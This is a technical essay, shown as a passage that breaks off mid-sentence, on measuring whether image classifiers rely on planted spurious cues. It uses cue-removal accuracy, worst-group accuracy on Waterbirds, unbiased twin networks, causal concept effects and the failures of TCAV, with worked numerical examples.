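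Many networks will fall in between. Suppose a network uses the furniture in the 60 percent of kitchen and office pictures where it is unmistakable, and follows the umbrella in the other 40 percent. It would score 98 percent on the same-bias test set, 80 percent on the cue-free set and 60 percent on the fully mismatched set. If it had memorised the exceptions in the training set, its overfitting gap would be only 2 points, smaller than any in the table, even though it relies on the umbrella for 40 percent of the pictures. The 18-point drop from the same-bias set to the cue-free set reveals this reliance, which a reader could miss by looking only at the 80 percent cue-free accuracy.

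### Measurements for an accuracy argument

An argument from accuracy therefore has to start with held-out images. The same-bias test set comes first, because setting it aside takes no extra work and above-chance accuracy on it rules out pure memorising. If the network does no better than chance on this set, it has learned no useful general rule, and the other test sets add little.

Unless the bias is complete, the same-bias set contains some exceptions, and the experimenter should score these separately. A set of 2,000 test pictures with a 95 percent bias has 100 exceptions. The network that follows the umbrella would get almost none of them right, and the network that uses the furniture would get about 90. At a true accuracy of 90 percent, the score on 100 pictures typically varies by about 3 points between samples, so 100 exceptions are more than enough to tell the two networks apart. At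 the same bias, Biswas's 17 validation pictures would include about one exception. If the bias is complete, there are no exceptions, and the experimenter has to make mismatched pictures.

The cue-free set should consist of the same held-out photographs with the cue left out, because different photographs might be easier or harder. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted background sounds in recordings and tested each trained model with and without the planted sound. Four of the five planted pairings, such as birds with wind, gave the model an advantage that it lost when the sound was missing. For the fifth, dogs with a clock, there was no significant change, so there was no evidence that the model had learned the pairing. The test is therefore worth running even when a cue has been planted deliberately.

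As a control, researchers should run the same tests on an otherwise identical network trained with umbrellas equally often in kitchens and offices. Accuracy on the fully mismatched set is useful when removing the umbrella lowers a network's accuracy only slightly, because a network that uses the umbrella only in doubtful cases may lose little accuracy when it is missing but more when it indicates the wrong room.

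All of these figures should be available for each class as well as on average, and for several networks trained from different random starts. Training accuracy is still modestly useful alongside them. If it is low, as with Inception on the insects, the network has not fitted its training images, and if accuracy then doesn't drop when the cue is removed, that may only mean that training failed.

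## Accuracy when the planted cue is removed or mismatched

A direct way to test whether a network depends on a planted cue is to remove the cue from the test pictures and count how many the network still gets right. Yang and Kim tried this first on two networks whose behaviour they could predict, and then on networks trained on pictures of dogs in the bamboo forests.

### Taking out the objects or the scenes

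For the first experiment, Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object from COCO, including backpacks, birds and dogs, into ten kinds of scene from MiniPlaces. They made 1,000 pictures for each pairing, or 100,000 in all. Each object appears equally often in each scene, so the object does not predict the scene. Every picture has two correct labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom".

Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels. Both were ResNet50s, 50-layer convolutional networks, already trained to classify ImageNet images. They fine-tuned all the layers on 90 percent of the pictures and tested on the rest. They also tested both networks on the objects against plain grey and on the original scenes with no object.

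| Accuracy (percent) | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene with no object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Each network's accuracy fell to about 10 percent, or chance, on images without the content its labels named, but did not fall on images without the other content. The scene network was slightly more accurate with no object, probably because a pasted object hides part of the scene. It had trained on tens of thousands of pictures with pasted objects without coming to depend on them, as expected when the objects don't help predict the label.

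### Dogs in one to ten kinds of place

In the second experiment the object did help. Yang and Kim trained a separate network on each of their ten versions of the dataset with dogs. Each version has 10,000 pictures, labelled only by scene. They write k for the share of scene classes that have a dog in every picture, so at k = 0.1 only the bamboo forests have dogs. They measured how often each network recognised bamboo forests with and without the dog. The cue-removal drop is the difference between the two rates.

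| k | Classes with dogs | With dog (percent) | Without dog (percent) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 98 | 77 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 96 | 81 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 96 | 78 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 95 | 81 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 92 | 93 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 92 | 93 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 95 | 93 | 2 |

The results look more like a step than the general decrease in the drop with increasing k that Yang and Kim describe. The drop averages about 18 points up to k = 0.6, with no clear trend, and zero from k = 0.7. The variation on either side of the step could easily be chance. If the team held out a tenth of these datasets too, each test had about 100 bamboo forests, which gives a drop of 19 points a standard error of 4 or 5. The step is too large to explain by chance in this way, but with only one network for each k,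 it is unknown whether retraining would produce the step at the same k.

Without the dog, the networks still scored between 75 and 81 percent, so they had learned to recognise the scene too. A network that had learned only to associate dogs with bamboo forests would have scored close to zero, because its only cue was missing. The result is a little surprising at k = 0.1, where the dog alone was enough to identify every bamboo forest in the training set.

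Other planted cues have reduced accuracy more. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* reports an experiment in which each of the ten CIFAR10 classes had its own border colour. When the colour matched the class in half of the training pictures, a small convolutional network classified 78.2 percent of border-free pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 74.8 percent when the colour matched in 80 percent of the training pictures, to 58.5 percent at 95 percent, and to 10.2 percent, or chance, when it always matched.

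A network can learn the whole task from the borders if every class has its own colour, but if only the bamboo forests have a cue, it still has to tell the other nine classes apart by their scenery. Yang and Kim's networks were also pretrained on ImageNet. The network's design matters too. Three versions of a larger network, ResNet18, scored 50.5, 69.8 and 78.1 percent without borders after training on pictures in which the colour matched the class 95 percent of the time. They differed only in whether and how they rescaled their internal activity during training. These were single runs, but the range is wide enough that generalising from one network to another is risky.

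### What a dog, or a missing dog, indicates

A dog narrows the ten possible places to 10 × k. A network that used only the dog and guessed among the remaining places would recognise a bamboo forest every time at k = 0.1, half the time at 0.2, a fifth of the time at 0.5 and a tenth of the time at 1.0. If the dog were the only cue used, the drop in accuracy should shrink quickly at first and then level off as k increases, but the results did not follow this pattern.

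It also matters which other places have dogs. Suppose the network tends to mistake bamboo forests mainly for one other kind of place. A dog would help it tell the two apart only while that place has no dogs, however many other places still lack them. The drop would then stay level until that place received dogs, and vanish all at once. This would explain the step if the seventh class to receive dogs was the one that looks most like a bamboo forest. This is only a guess, but one could check it by listing the wrong answers that the networks gave for bamboo forests without dogs. Up to k = 0.6, most of those answers should be the same place.

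At every k below 1.0, all the bamboo forests in training had dogs and some other classes had none, so removing the dog also gives a network evidence for those other classes. The bamboo forests without dogs are therefore a mismatched test set as well as a cue-free one. A network that gave the missing dog full weight would misclassify all of them, whether k was 0.1 or 0.9. None of the ten networks came close to misclassifying them all.

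Some planted cues vary in strength instead of being present or absent. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) put a watermark on every face in a dataset and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. Erasing the watermark wouldn't produce a neutral picture, because a faint watermark already signals a face that isn't smiling. An experimenter could get pictures that favour no class by giving every class its own object and leaving the object out of the same share of pictures in each class.

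### Dogs added to other places

Yang and Kim's test covers only bamboo forests, so it can't detect false alarms, such as a network answering "bamboo forest" for a corn field with a dog added. At k = 0.1, a network that answers "bamboo forest" whenever it detects bamboo or a dog would get every bamboo forest right with or without the dog, so its accuracy drop would be zero, but it would get every corn field with a dog wrong. A network that requires both bamboo and a dog would drop 100 points, but adding a dog to a corn field would never make it answer "bamboo forest".

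A drop of zero therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores the cue. At k = 0.7 to 0.9, the dog no longer helped the networks recognise bamboo forests, but it could still have made them less likely to predict the one to three kinds of place that had no dogs in training. Adding dogs to images of those places would show whether it did. Adebayo and colleagues test for this kind of error by adding a hospital tag to X-rays that lack one.

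### Accuracy by group

Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue in the test pictures, called a group, reveals both kinds of error. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the usual dataset for measuring it.

The waterbird class contains seabirds, such as albatrosses and gulls, and waterfowl, such as mallards. All other species are landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. Bamboo forest, a class in Yang and Kim's dataset, is part of the cue here. The background matches the bird 95 percent of the time in training, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets it matches half the time, so that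 there are enough exceptions to measure.

Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, to show how the network would do on pictures with the original bias. Waterbirds on land then count for about 1.2 percent of the average, so a network could get every one of them wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

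With ordinary training, a ResNet50 had an average test accuracy of 97.3 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent. Two methods meant to keep the network from fitting its training pictures perfectly lowered both figures. A strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7 percent average and 21.3 percent worst-group accuracy, and stopping training early gave 93.8 and 6.7 percent. A rule that uses only the background would score 95 percent on average and zero on pictures whose background doesn't match the label, and the network trained with early stopping performed much like that rule.

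Other teams have since reported different worst-group accuracies for ordinary training on Waterbirds. The figure was 63.7 percent in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), 65.0 percent in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) and 70.7 percent in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023). Average accuracy was between 97 and 98.1 percent in all three. In the first of these, adding data augmentation raised worst-group accuracy to 80.7 percent. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, worst-group accuracy for the small network from the border experiment stayed between 7 and 10 percent.

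The averaging method also makes a large difference. The network with a worst-group accuracy of 70.7 percent averaged 98.1 percent when the groups were weighted as in training, but 88.1 percent when all four were weighted equally.

The problem persists in recent work. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 97.3 percent accuracy for landbirds on land and 56.5 percent for waterbirds on land. Only the type of bird differs between these groups, but the gap doesn't prove that the background causes the errors. A network might do worse on waterbirds against any background because they make up less than a quarter of the training set, and a gull cut out and pasted into a forest might be hard to see. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water rules out the first explanation. Ruling out the second would require a network trained on the same cutouts with no correlation between bird and background.

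The result is similar with more classes. *Take One Gram* also used a dataset of ten kinds of COCO object placed on scenes from Places. Each picture is labelled by its object, and the backgrounds correlate with the objects. Ordinary training gave 95.5 percent accuracy on test pictures with the same correlation and 71.9 percent on pictures where the backgrounds had changed.

### How stable the scores are

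Judging by the spreads these papers report, retraining the same network changes its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 2 or 3 points. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 5,794 test pictures, of which several hundred must be waterbirds on land, so chance in the choice of pictures adds about 2 points. The gap between 56.5 and 70.7 percent is too large for either to explain, so differences in the training set-up probably account for much of it. A worst-group accuracy applies to one network trained in one way, and shouldn't be taken as a property of the planted bias.

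The scores become much less stable when exceptions are scarce. Delzer and Bender used 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures to imitate medical research, where data are often limited. In most of their datasets, a group of exceptions had 8 pictures in training and only 2 in validation, so a network's validation accuracy on that group could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. If its true accuracy is 40 percent, it will get both pictures wrong 36 percent of the time and both right 16 percent of the time.

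With four groups, each of those two pictures accounts for 12.5 points of the group average. In one dataset, the network had to detect cancer in tissue samples, and the cue was a colour cast that came from the hospital. Its accuracy averaged over groups was 75.0 percent in validation and 55.3 percent in a test with 1,700 pictures per group. For blond hair, with sex as the cue, the two figures happened to be close, at 71.4 and 72.7 percent. Nobody could have told from the validation figures alone which one was close to the test accuracy.

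This also affects comparisons between methods for removing a bias, because researchers usually choose among versions of a network by their validation scores. On the watermarked faces, Delzer and Bender tried a method that gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors. Its worst-group accuracy was 4.8 percent with correct group labels and 40.8 percent with labels from an automatic method, even though only a fifth of the pictures the automatic method assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. They attribute reversals of this kind mostly to the tiny validation groups.

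Their test scores are more reliable because most test groups had at least 400 pictures, but the score for blond men comes from only 165 and has a standard error of nearly 4 points. They also trained only one uncorrected network for each version of a dataset, so the baseline figures don't measure how much results would change with retraining.

Taking the lowest of several group scores can make chance variation look like a mild bias. If a network's true accuracy is 90 percent on all four groups and each has 100 test pictures, the lowest score will typically be around 87 percent. Which group scores lowest can also change by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested prompts for language models and found that, on one dataset, the lowest-scoring group remained the lowest in fewer than half of the random resamples of the test data. The worst group was steadier in *Calibration Beats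 Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), where one group was the worst in 85 to 100 percent of evaluations of ordinary training, although that paper measured how often a set of candidate labels contained the right one, not accuracy. An experimenter who plants a bias knows which groups break the correlation, and can easily avoid the problem by naming them before looking at any scores.

Even a large group contains different kinds of examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the small group in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy then dropped notably for most of the training methods it compared, including a drop of about 34.7 percent for one of them. Their earlier scores had depended partly on which species were pictured in the forest.

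### Planted colour

A colour cue may be impossible to remove, since every object has some colour, so Kim and colleagues changed it instead. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a typical colour for each digit. Then they recoloured all the test digits in the typical colour of one class, such as the red of the zeros, and counted how often the network gave each answer.

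Whatever the true digit, the network's answers were concentrated in particular classes, which depended on the colour. The colours for 1 and 3 were similar shades of blue-green and produced similar patterns of error. These wrong answers are stronger evidence that the network used colour than a fall in accuracy alone, because a network that was merely bad at recognising oddly coloured digits would not be expected to make different mistakes for different colours.

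With photographs of dogs and cats, the team could use a fully mismatched test set. A network trained on bright dogs and dark cats correctly classified 75.0 percent of the dark dogs and bright cats. One trained on dark dogs and bright cats correctly classified 66.5 percent of the bright dogs and dark cats. Going by brightness alone would have scored zero, so both networks had mostly learned to recognise the animals. Kim and colleagues' own training method, which discourages a network from encoding the colour, raised the two figures to 90.3 and 87.3 percent, so the lower scores weren't just due to the reversed pictures being harder.

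In the face experiment, one network learned to tell women from men using only women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and another using only women of 40 or over and men under 30. On faces that all reversed the pairing of age and sex in their training data, the two networks were about equally accurate, at 59.9 and 57.8 percent. On a test set that mixed both pairings, the first scored 84.4 percent and the second 69.8 percent, so the make-up of that test set misleadingly makes the second look far more biased.

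Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy on faces with the same bias as in training, but it can be calculated from their other results. The training material contains 36,004 young women and older men and 16,800 young men and older women, and the test set is a random sample from the same source. About 68 percent of the test faces therefore match the first network's training data, and 32 percent match the second's. To reach their overall scores, the first network must have been right on about 96 percent of the faces that matched its training, and the second on about 95 percent. Both lost around 36 or 37 points when the correlation reversed. The 15-point difference between their scores on the full test set comes almost entirely from its having more faces that match the first network's training.

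### Unfamiliar pictures and unbiased twins

A fall in accuracy might have nothing to do with the cue. An edited picture can be unlike anything in the training set, and a network may do badly on such pictures whatever it has learned. Yang and Kim raise this objection to tests that delete the pixels a heat map marks as important. Without retraining, it is hard to tell how much of the fall occurs because the edited pictures are unfamiliar. Retraining on them avoids this problem but produces a different network from the one under study.

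Their own tests are less vulnerable, because removing a pasted dog restores an ordinary photograph. Unfamiliar pictures also don't always lower accuracy. The object network did better on plain grey backgrounds than on scenes, even though none of its training pictures had a plain grey background. The scene network scored 9.8 percent on the same pictures, and since the object network could classify them, the scene network failed because the scenery was gone.

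The objection applies more strongly to the coloured borders. When the colour always matched the class, every training picture had a border, so the network was never trained on pictures without one. That could explain some of the fall in accuracy to 10.2 percent. Training a network on pictures with randomly coloured borders would show how much, but the weakest correlation in that series was 50 percent, which is still a useful cue with ten classes.

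A network trained with random colours would be an unbiased twin. Jiang, Li and Whitehill (2022), in *Can the Mathematical Correctness of Object Configurations Affect the Accuracy*, compared biased networks with such twins throughout. They used handwritten digits to make pictures of subtraction problems, such as 63 − 56 = 07, and trained a convolutional network to name all eight symbols. In the biased training set every equation was correct, so a network could either read the answer from its pixels or work it out from the other two numbers. For the twin, they shuffled the answers among the problems, which kept the same set of answers but left fewer than 2 percent of the equations correct. No problem in the test set had appeared in training.

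They ran the same comparison on three other tasks. In two, the network had to locate and name each symbol in a larger picture, which showed subtraction problems in one task and algebra problems with solutions in the other. In the third, it had to find two coloured particles at three moments, and the planted rule was that the particles moved and collided according to the laws of physics. The twin for the particle task trained on an equal mix of lawful and random positions. Scores for all three tasks are mean average precision, a standard measure that combines finding objects with naming them.

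| Score (percent) | Biased, rule holds | Biased, rule broken | Twin, rule holds | Twin, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading subtraction | 96.65 | 93.44 | 95.46 | 95.46 |
| Locating subtraction symbols | 98.94 | 98.30 | 98.26 | 98.26 |
| Locating algebra symbols | 98.56 | 98.56 | 98.58 | 98.58 |
| Locating particles | 99.01 | 80.74 | 98.88 | 98.89 |

In the reading task, the biased network's accuracy fell by 3.21 points when the sums were wrong. The twin did equally well on both test sets, so pictures of wrong sums are no harder to read. Compared with the twin, relying on the arithmetic raised the biased network's accuracy by 1.19 points when the sums were right and lowered it by 2.02 points when they were wrong. Both effects are small, but Jiang and colleagues found them statistically reliable when averaged over five training runs. The accuracy figures also include the minus and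 equals signs, which are the same in every picture. If the networks always read those two correctly, the loss on the digits alone was about 4.3 points.

Results differed on the other tasks. In locating subtraction symbols, the biased network did better when the rule held and no measurably worse when it was broken, so the drop between the two conditions came entirely from losing that gain. The algebra task showed no effect, even though the rule was in every training picture. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the rule was too hard for the network to learn. On the particle task, the biased network lost more than 18 points, but this result rests on one training run per network.

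In a further test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the answer to each sum with pure noise, so a network could get it only by doing the arithmetic. The biased network got both missing digits right 3.06 percent of the time, and its twin 1.85 percent. The difference is statistically reliable, and they count it as further evidence that the biased network uses arithmetic. But always guessing the most common answer would be right 2.9 percent of the time, and another of their networks, trained to work out the answer from the problem alone, was right 90.9 percent of the time. The biased network may have learned more arithmetic than it could apply to a picture with noise in place of two of its eight symbols. If so, the unfamiliar input hid the network's reliance on arithmetic, whereas the usual worry is that such input makes a network appear to rely on something it doesn't.

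With a twin, an experimenter can subtract the effect of the editing from the cue-removal drop:

excess drop = (biased network's drop) − (twin's drop)

The k = 1.0 network in Yang and Kim's series can serve as a control. All ten of its classes have dogs, so the dog gives no information about the place, and removing it lowered that network's accuracy by 2 points. At k = 0.1 the drop was 19 points, so the excess drop is 17 points, about three times its standard error if each test had 100 bamboo forest images.

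The subtraction is fair only if the edited pictures are at least as unfamiliar to the twin as to the biased network. They are here, because the twin (k = 1.0) was trained on no pictures without dogs, while the biased network (k = 0.1) was trained on nine classes of them. A twin trained with dogs in half the pictures of every class would be familiar with both kinds. Testing it could show whether bamboo forests are harder to recognise without a dog in front of them, but would underestimate the effect of an unfamiliar picture.

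## The causal effect of a planted object on the classifier's output

For each picture, a classifier gives every class an output between 0 and 1, and these outputs add up to 1. Accuracy changes only when the network changes its answer. If removing an umbrella lowers the output for "kitchen" from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is still "kitchen" and the cue-removal drop is zero. The output is a finer measure than accuracy, and an experimenter can record how much it changes after adding an object to a picture or removing it.

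Goyal and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the causal concept effect. They use "concept" to mean anything a person could name in a picture, such as a car, a colour or night-time.

### Finding the object and adding it

Goyal and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which bicycles and cars often appear together. Even if a network recognises bicycles without using the cars, its average output for "bicycle" will be higher on pictures with cars, because more of those pictures contain bicycles. But editing the cars out would hardly change its output.

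The causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the output for one class on picture I, and E is the average over pictures. As before, do(C = 1) means the experimenter puts the object in, and do(C = 0) means they take it out. The plain comparison has the same formula without the "do", so it compares pictures that happen to contain the object with pictures that don't.

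In a hypothetical example, a network classifies pictures as kitchens or offices. The experimenter makes two versions of each of four pictures, identical except that only one contains a red umbrella, and records the network's output for "kitchen" on both.

| Picture | With umbrella | Without umbrella | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Kitchen B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
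| Office A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Office B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The causal concept effect is 0.25. Suppose that in the original dataset both kitchens had the umbrella and neither office did. The plain comparison would then subtract the average for the offices without umbrellas, 0.15, from the average for the kitchens with them, 0.875. The result, 0.725, is nearly three times the causal effect because it also includes the difference between kitchens and offices.

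The calculation needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. But the experimenter has to be able to change one concept without changing the others, which Goyal and colleagues note may not be possible when concepts are mutually exclusive.

### Bathrooms and showers

Goyal and colleagues pasted one object, always at the same size and place, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. They took a ResNet-50 trained to classify the 365 categories of Places and fine-tuned a separate copy for each setting to tell the two classes apart. The last column lists the effects on the output for "bathroom".

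| Object in bathrooms / showers (percent) | Accuracy from the object alone (percent) | Effect if the network used only the object | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.130 |
| 95 / 5 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.604 |
| 99 / 1 | 99 | 0.98 | 0.694 |
| 99 / 50 | 74.5 | 0.64 | 0.328 |

The two middle columns are calculated, not measured. The accuracies come from the umbrella rule described earlier. The effects assume a network that ignores the room and outputs the true frequency of bathrooms among pictures with or without the object. In the 95 and 5 version, 95 percent of the pictures with the object are bathrooms, as are 5 percent of those without it, so such a network would output 0.95 with the object and 0.05 without it, an effect of 0.90.

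The effect of 0.13 is much smaller than the effect of 0.694, but the object was also much less predictive of the class in that version. Each measured effect is about 50% to 70% of the effect calculated for a network that uses only the object, so the networks' use of the object varied less than the raw effects suggest. A measured effect could exceed the calculated one, because an overconfident network could output nearly 1 with the object and nearly 0 without it.

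The measured effects fall in the same order as the calculated ones. This order is more reliable than the exact figures, which come from one network per setting.

Goyal and colleagues chose this pair because the two classes were so easily confused. With more distinct classes, the networks tended not to use the object, and the effect was zero. They mention this only in passing and give no figures for those pairs, but it matters as much as the table. The table shows that a network can come to depend on a pasted object even after training on a huge collection of ordinary scenes, but not how often this happens. With two clearly different places it probably doesn't, so an experimenter who pastes an object into one of them may well be wrong to assume that the network has learned it.

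### Coloured bars

In the coloured-bar experiment described earlier, Goyal and colleagues could measure the effect of colour exactly, because they could switch a bar's colour and change nothing else. When 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red, the network ignored colour and the effect was zero, although colour alone would have given the right answer nine times out of ten. The effect was also zero at 60 and 40 percent, but it was 0.47 at 98 and 2 percent and 0.58 at 99 and 1 percent.

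The strength of the correlation therefore doesn't determine the effect. A 90 percent correlation had no effect on the bars, where the direction is plain to see, while a 60 percent correlation had some effect on bathrooms and showers.

The effect also depends on the network's design. On handwritten digits with a typical colour for each digit, Goyal and colleagues found that colour tended to affect a very deep network more than one with two convolutional layers. For the deep network, the average effect per class rose from 0.058 to 0.094 as the shades became more consistent within each digit. The maximum possible in that experiment was 0.2.

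### Why the plain comparison overstates reliance

Goyal and colleagues also computed the plain comparison and a popular concept score, TCAV, for each network. The cue for the bars is the colour red.

| Pictures | Cue in the two classes (percent) | True effect | Plain comparison | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 / 40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 98 / 2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99 / 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
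| Bars | 99 / 50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes | 60 / 40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 95 / 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | 99 / 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 99 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

A perfect classifier that ignores colour would give a plain comparison close to the 0.21 in the first row. Such a classifier outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one. Because 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, its average output is 0.60 on red bars and 0.40 on green bars, a difference of 0.20. Any perfect classifier would give the same difference, because it depends only on the dataset.

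The problem gets worse with a stronger bias. In a 95/5 version, the plain comparison would be 0.90 both for a perfect classifier that ignores the cue and for a network that uses only the cue and whose outputs match the true frequencies. The cue's true effect is 0 for the first and 0.90 for the second, so the plain comparison can't distinguish between them.

### How TCAV works and where it fails

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced "testing with concept activation vectors", or TCAV. The method uses the network's internal activations instead of editing pictures. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures for comparison, and trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary and points towards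 the striped pictures.

The next step is to take pictures of one class, such as zebras, and calculate for each whether a tiny step along v would raise the network's score for that class. If h is the class score as a function of the layer's activity a, the sensitivity is the slope of h in the direction v:

S = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is above zero. A random direction would give a score near 0.5. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, to test whether the score differs reliably from 0.5.

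A TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive slope, whereas the causal concept effect measures how much the classifier's output changes. A score of 0.72 beside an effect of 0.13 doesn't mean that TCAV overstated the effect by 0.59, because a tiny positive slope counts as much as a steep one. TCAV failed more clearly on the bars, where the score was 0.76 at 60 and 40 percent and 1.0, the highest possible, at 90 and 10 percent, although the networks' answers didn't depend on colour at all.

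Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably made the method's results misleading. A toy case shows how this could happen. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, M for the object and Z for the scene, and the network's score for "bathroom" is Z alone. If most of the pictures used to define the object are bathrooms, the probe can separate them partly by Z, and the vector might be (0.99, 0.14) instead of (1, 0). The slope of the bathroom score along this vector is then 0.14 for every picture. Because every slope is positive, the TCAV score is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the vector's Z component were a hundred times smaller.

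Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had tested TCAV on a planted cue, with better results. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. To see what each network used, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores agreed closely with this check. For cabs, the networks did well without captions and the score for the picture content was high. They defined the caption concept using captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels, so those examples contained no intact cab or cucumber that could bias the concept vector. This may be why the method worked. Someone testing a pasted object with TCAV could also define its concept using examples pasted on scrambled pictures.

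A concept vector can tilt away from the concept's true direction even when the concept isn't correlated with the class. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) built a two-dimensional example in which the network was insensitive to the concept by design, and took all the pictures that defined the concept from a single class. The usual concept vector still tilted to avoid unrelated noise, and the measured sensitivity depended on the direction of that noise. They suggest using the average activity with the concept minus the average without it, which gave the correct sensitivity of zero.

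With a planted bias, though, this difference of averages would also include the difference between bathrooms and showers. An experiment by Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, supports that worry. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to use one. They then added the artefact to the audit pictures, pairing it with melanoma more and more often until the correlation between the two reached 0.94. Both the usual concept vectors and those of Pahde and colleagues assigned the artefact substantial importance. Rane and colleagues' own method, which divides a layer's variation among all the labelled concepts and the class at once, assigned it less than 1 percent in the last two layers. They still recommend checking the method's findings with targeted tests, because it too relies on observed correlations.

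### When the object cannot be pasted

Many concepts cannot be added to a photograph by pasting in a cutout. Measuring the effect of a doctor's sex on a classifier's output, for example, would require the same photograph with a woman in the man's place. Goyal and colleagues approximate such pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Their network also takes the class and the concept as inputs, so it can build two pictures from the same code, one with the concept and one without.

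They used it in two ways. The first starts from random codes and compares pairs of wholly generated pictures. For the bathrooms and showers, where the true effects were known, its estimates were close: 0.154 against a true effect of 0.130 in the 60 and 40 version, and 0.543 against 0.604 in the 95 and 5 version. The second starts from a real photograph, so it can be used to study a chosen set of pictures, such as the network's mistakes. It was much less accurate for the bathrooms and showers, estimating only 0.262 in the 95 and 5 version. For the bars with 99 and 50 percent red, it nearly missed the effect, estimating 0.04 instead of 0.39.

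The ranking was different on celebrity faces. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell women from men in datasets where blond hair appeared mostly on women. They had no true effect to compare against, so they used an estimate from StarGAN, another image generator. When 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men were blond, StarGAN's estimate was 0.468, and the two autoencoder methods gave 0.479 and 0.474. This agreement is weaker evidence than the scene results because two generators can make the same mistake.

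A generator can learn the correlation under study. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator meant to add a bicycle may also add a car, and the classifier's response to the car would then count as an effect of the bicycle. Newer generators still have this problem. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that models which edit pictures from written instructions rely on correlations in their training data, so even a minor edit can change other things in the picture.

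Two checks can expose a bad generator. The irrelevant dummy described earlier should have almost no effect, while changing the class itself, for example turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large one. In Goyal and colleagues' digit experiment, the effect of changing the class was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. A generator that passes both checks can still misrepresent the concept of interest.

### What the average leaves out

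The effect depends on which pictures the experimenter averages over. In the umbrella example, the average effect is 0.125 for kitchen A and office A, and 0.375 for kitchen B and office B. Part of the reason is that outputs can't go above 1. If an umbrella multiplies the odds of "kitchen" by nine, it raises an output of 0.5 to 0.9, but an output of 0.99 only to 0.999. An umbrella can therefore have a large effect on the network's output for ambiguous rooms and almost none for clear ones.

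Opposite effects can also cancel. Suppose a pasted object raises the output for "bathroom" by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half because it covers the sink. The average effect is zero, although the object changed every output. An experimenter who has the pairs can easily detect this by looking at each pair's difference before averaging.

Another way to measure the effect is to count changed answers instead of averaging outputs. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use the probability of sufficiency. Given a picture without an umbrella that the network classifies as an office, this is the probability that adding an umbrella would change the answer to "kitchen". Without umbrellas, the network in the example classifies three of the four pictures as offices. Adding the umbrella changes two of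 those answers, so the probability is two thirds, compared with an average effect of 0.25. Adebayo and colleagues count much the same thing in their hospital tag test, described earlier.

### Changing a property gradually

Fur colour and hair colour come in degrees, and comparing only the two extremes can miss what happens between them. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, therefore change a property of one picture in small steps. They give an editing model a written instruction, such as to darken the fur, and raise a setting that controls how strongly the model follows it. They run each edited picture through the classifier and average the size of the slope of its output:

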